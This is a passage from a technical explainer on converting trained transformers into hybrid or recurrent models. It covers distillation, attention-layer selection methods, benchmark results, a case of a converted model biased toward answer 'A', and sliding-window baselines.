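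The damage is much greater when answers are long. For Nemotron 3 Super, Liou and colleagues sorted the GPQA questions into four groups by the length of the model's answers with a 32-bit state. With a single 4-bit state, the loss was at most 2 points in the two groups with shorter answers, but 21 and 28 points in the two with longer answers. A test with short answers can therefore miss the damage that a low-precision state does to long chains of reasoning.

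## Can a trained transformer be converted into a recurrent model?

Developers can convert a trained transformer into a hybrid, which keeps full attention in only some layers, using a tiny fraction of the original training data. The hybrid keeps most of the transformer's abilities but usually gets worse at retrieving details from long texts. Conversions that remove full attention from every layer lose far more, and they often perform worse than the original transformer with its attention limited to a sliding window, which requires no retraining.

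Converting a trained transformer is attractive because it costs less than pretraining a new model. Pretraining a large model takes trillions of tokens, which most research groups can't afford. Chen, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right*, converted Alibaba's Qwen3 transformers into hybrids using 2.3 billion tokens, less than 0.01% of the models' pretraining data.

### The usual steps

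Softmax attention and linear attention both compute a query, a key and a value for each token, so a new recurrent layer can start with the trained attention layer's matrices for computing them. Parts that attention lacks, such as decay gates, start from default values. Where several query heads share one key-value head, Chen and colleagues copy the shared matrices to give each recurrent head its own. A recurrent layer has no cache, so it doesn't need sharing to save cache memory.

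Each new layer then learns to imitate the layer it replaces. It receives the input that the old layer receives in the original model, called the teacher, and training reduces the squared difference between the two layers' outputs. All other weights stay fixed.

Small errors still add up over dozens of layers. The next step therefore trains the whole converted model, the student, to give each possible next token $y$ the same probability as the teacher does. The usual measure of disagreement is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

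$$D = \sum_y p_{\text{teacher}}(y)\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(y)}{p_{\text{student}}(y)}$$

If the teacher gives two candidate tokens probabilities of 90% and 10% and the student gives them 60% and 40%, $D$ is 0.23. $D$ is zero only if the probabilities agree. Ordinary training shows a model only which token came next. The teacher supplies a probability for every token in the vocabulary, so the student gets more information from each position. Many conversion methods end with some training on longer texts.

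Two methods from 2024 made conversion popular. *The Mamba in the Llama*, by Junxiong Wang and others, built hybrids of attention and Mamba layers using 20 billion training tokens. LoLCATs, by Michael Zhang and others, needed only 40 million. It combined linear attention with a small sliding window and fine-tuned the model by training small added matrices. Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Sliding-window beats linear attention* that LoLCATs models kept 83% of their teachers' MMLU scores on average. A model without full attention from *The Mamba in the Llama* kept 68%.

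### Apple's two-stage recipe

Distilling a transformer directly into Mamba works badly. Moudgil, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried it at Apple in *Attention to Mamba*, and perplexity stayed above 100. Their recipe first converts the transformer to linear attention, and then to Mamba.

The first stage replaces softmax attention with linear attention and trains only its feature map, a small network called Hedgehog, to make each layer's output match the teacher's. Because Mamba-2 without decay is linear attention, the second stage can reuse the queries, keys and values in a Mamba layer. The decay factor starts at 1, and the convolution and output gate start with settings that leave their input unchanged, so the Mamba layer initially produces the same output as the linear attention layer. Training can then improve on that output through ordinary next-token prediction, without the teacher.

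They also keep the normaliser by appending a 1 to every value. The extra row of the state then adds up the keys, giving the running sum $z_t$ from the original linear attention.

The teacher was Pythia-1B, trained on 300 billion tokens. The conversion used 10 billion tokens and took about 33 hours on eight A100 chips. The table compares the result with linear attention alone, trained on the same number of tokens.

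| Test | Teacher | Linear attention | Mamba student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 13.86 | 14.89 | 14.01 |
| Lambada, predicting a passage's last word | 42.1 | 30.6 | 32.7 |
| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions on a passage | 60.8 | 54.8 | 55.4 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a continuation | 47.2 | 40.8 | 42.4 |
| ARC-Easy, science questions | 57.0 | 52.7 | 53.2 |
| ARC-Challenge, harder science questions | 27.1 | 26.5 | 27.2 |

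The student's perplexity is only 0.15 above the teacher's, a difference of 0.011 in loss, but its Lambada score is 9 points lower. Moudgil and colleagues attribute this gap to the test's reliance on recall, since the missing word appears earlier in about 80% of Lambada passages. The perplexity comparison probably also favors the student, because it trained on the same collection of web text as the passages used to measure perplexity, while the teacher trained on a broader mixture.

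Mamba's extra parts account for only about half of the improvement over linear attention. The rest comes from dividing the training tokens differently between the two stages. With an even split, as in the linear attention baseline, the student reached a perplexity of 14.47. Giving the first stage 10% of the tokens and the second 90% lowered it to 14.01. Both stages are necessary, though, since skipping the first gave 15.74.

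At 16,000 tokens of text, the student generated 8.5 times as many tokens per second as the teacher when each ran at its best batch size on one A100. For a single user, it was about half as fast as the teacher.

### Choosing which attention layers to keep

A converted hybrid keeps full attention in some layers, usually a quarter of them. In a model with 28 layers, there are about 1.2 million ways to choose the seven that keep it. Chen and colleagues replace full attention in one layer at a time, then keep it in the layers where replacing it hurts recall most relative to common-sense reasoning. This method ignores interactions between layers, so two layers may each look dispensable only because the other can perform the same function.

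Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models*, consider all layers at once with a method called FlashMorph. They give every layer both an attention branch and a trained recurrent branch, and mix the two outputs with a gate $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$h = \alpha\,h_{\text{attention}} + (1-\alpha)\,h_{\text{recurrent}}$$

The gates start at 1, and all other weights stay fixed. The training texts contain ten random passkeys of 32 words each, which the model must repeat at the end. The loss is the mixed layers' deviation from the teacher at the answer tokens plus 0.1 times the sum of the gates. A gate therefore stays high only where attention helps with retrieval. The layers with the highest gates keep their attention, and the usual distillation follows. For a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, choosing the layers took 20 million tokens and 2.1 GPU hours, compared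 with 15.4 GPU hours for Chen and colleagues' method and more than 1,000 for two others.

The mixture differs from the final model, in which each layer has only one branch and receives the output of the layers below it. Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore test real hybrids in FlashMorph2, an improved version described in *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models*. At each training step, FlashMorph2 draws a set of exactly seven attention layers, runs the complete hybrid, compares its predictions with the teacher's, and updates both the layer scores and the model's weights. Once it has chosen the layers, it discards those weights and starts the main distillation afresh.

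The two changes help only when used together. With weight updates but without complete hybrids, the method put all seven attention layers in the last third of the model, and the RULER score fell from 74.5 to 44.9. With complete hybrids but fixed weights, the score was 69.6, also below the original FlashMorph's 73.1.

The whole conversion takes about 2.3 billion tokens. The table gives the RULER scores of the 1.7-billion-parameter model with Gated DeltaNet (GDN) layers and FlashMorph2's choice of attention layers.

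| Recurrent to attention layers | RULER |
|---|---|
| All attention (teacher) | 87.7 |
| 1:1 | 80.7 |
| 3:1 | 74.5 |
| 6:1 | 64.5 |
| All recurrent | 21.9 |

At 3:1, evenly spaced attention layers scored 67.5, so choosing the layers well gains 7 points but still leaves a gap of 13. This hybrid did slightly better than its teacher on common-sense tests and LongBench. The loss is greatest when the text contains many similar facts. On the hardest needle test of this kind, the hybrid scored 12.8% and the teacher 98.4%. Larger hybrids also fell short of their teachers. With Lightning Attention, 8- and 30-billion-parameter hybrids kept 82% and 85% of their teachers' RULER scores.

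In the controlled comparisons, hybrids trained from scratch with GDN at the same 3:1 ratio matched or beat transformers on recall, so the ratio alone doesn't explain the loss. Chen and colleagues also note that converted hybrids usually do worse than those trained from scratch.

### The model that kept answering "A"

A converted model can be seriously damaged even when its average loss is good. Bao (2026), in *Stuck on "A"*, converted 21 of the 28 layers of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to Kimi Delta Attention on a single rented GPU. After 57 million tokens of distillation, the student's loss was close to the teacher's, but it did little better than guessing on C-Eval, a Chinese multiple-choice exam with four options.

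To find out why, Bao wrote 161 new questions and asked the student each one four times, rotating the options so that the right answer appeared once under each letter. A model that recognises the answer should change its letter each time. The student chose "A" 81% of the time and gave the same letter all four times on 106 questions. Ordinary text contains few multiple-choice questions, so distillation had given the student little training in connecting an answer with its letter.

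The repair took 1,000 training steps on 8.2 million tokens of multiple-choice, poetry and translation questions. The student learned to match the teacher's probabilities only on the answers. In the multiple-choice questions, each correct option appeared equally often under every letter.

| | Teacher | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-Eval | 50.6% | 28.8% | 41.3% |
| Accuracy on the rotated questions | 66.5% | 36.2% | 53.7% |
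| Share of "A" answers | – | 81.1% | 58.5% |
| Questions with the same letter all four times | – | 106 | 47 |
| Loss on ordinary text | 2.81 | 2.94 | 2.98 |

The repair was too short to have plausibly taught the model the subjects on the exam, and it used no exam questions. Most of the recovered knowledge must therefore have survived the conversion. Nvidia's 8-billion-parameter Mamba models had similar trouble with answer letters, even though they were trained from scratch. The remaining 9-point gap may reflect lost knowledge, and Bao's result comes from one small model.

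### Training on the student's own text

Long answers cause a different failure. A converted model may predict the next word of a given text well, yet fall into repetition or unrelated prose when it writes thousands of tokens itself. Raje, Nayak and colleagues (2026) explain in *On-Policy Attention Linearization* that each mistake enters the recurrent state and affects every later prediction. Distillation on fixed texts does not train the student to recover from its own mistakes.

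In an added stage, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities at every token. The answers start at 512 tokens and double in length whenever progress stalls, up to 32,000. Training used 3 billion tokens in all, 2 billion of them in this stage. Hybrids made from Qwen3-4B and the 7-billion-parameter MiMo scored 92.0% and 93.8% on the competition problems of MATH-500, compared with 96.4% and 97.0% for their teachers. Over several mathematics tests, the two hybrids averaged 68% and 72%, while the best earlier converted model averaged 22%.

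Both hybrids also matched their teachers at finding a single hidden fact in up to 32,000 tokens, though this test is easy and the training included similar tasks. Still, Raje and colleagues simply kept every fourth attention layer, so better training may matter more than a better choice of layers. No one has compared these two approaches on the same model.

### A sliding window without retraining

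Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues at Microsoft object that most conversion papers omit the simplest alternative, which is to keep the transformer's parameters unchanged and let each token attend only to the most recent tokens and the first four in the text. The first tokens matter because softmax attention weights must add up to one. When no token is relevant to a head, its attention weight goes to the first tokens, and the model breaks down if it can't attend to them.

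With a window of 64 tokens, the unchanged transformers kept 93% of their MMLU scores and 99% of their average on six short tests. The best converted models did about as well, after training on hundreds of millions of tokens. One row looks suspicious because QwQ-32B has identical scores with and without the window on all six tests. Leaving out that row lowers the MMLU figure only to 92.5%.

On long-context tests, they report scores 2 to 10 times those of converted models. The table gives results on RULER's three single-needle tests at 4,096 tokens. The first four rows use the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and the last is Nvidia's purely recurrent 8-billion-parameter model, trained from scratch.

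| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 100 | 100 | 99.8 |
| Window of 512 with four first tokens | 19.0 | 23.0 | 23.0 |
| LoLCATs, window of 512 | 8.8 | 16.6 | 5.8 |
| Liger, window of 512 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mamba-2, trained from scratch | 100 | 98 | 83 |

The window does best among the converted models, but it also fails most of the time. It covers an eighth of the text, so if the fact can be anywhere, more than half of its successes would come from the fact happening to fall inside the window.

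LoLCATs and Liger combine linear attention with a window of the same size, and the linear part evidently didn't help here. It can be hard to tell which part of such a layer is responsible for the results, so *Untangling Component Imbalance in Hybrid Linear Attention Conversion Methods* (2025) fixes their shares at one half each.

Converted models beat the window on some tests. With a 64-token window, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model solved none of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, while QRWKV7, a version converted to use RWKV-7 layers, solved 30%. A 512-token window raised the Qwen2.5 model's score to 42%, but QRWKV7 was still better at writing code. On one of the two LongBench suites, a converted 32-billion-parameter Qwen scored 27.3, which was higher than every window size tested, including 17.4 for the 512-token window, but lower than the 37.9 for full attention.

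The objection applies to low-compute conversions that leave no full attention layers. Apple's student model is one of these, although Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues didn't test it. They excluded hybrids with full attention layers, so their results don't directly apply to the models of Lan, Raje and their colleagues. A fair test would compare those models with versions that keep the same full attention layers and use sliding windows in all the others. Neither FlashMorph paper includes this test.

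The result also does not settle the question for models trained from scratch. A converted layer inherits keys and queries suited to softmax attention, and it gets little training to learn what to store. Nvidia's Mamba-2 was trained on over a trillion tokens, and it found the needles that both the window and the converted models missed. Olmo Hybrid provides a closer comparison. Merrill and colleagues trained recurrent layers and sliding-window layers from scratch in otherwise similar models, and the recurrent layers did better on long texts.
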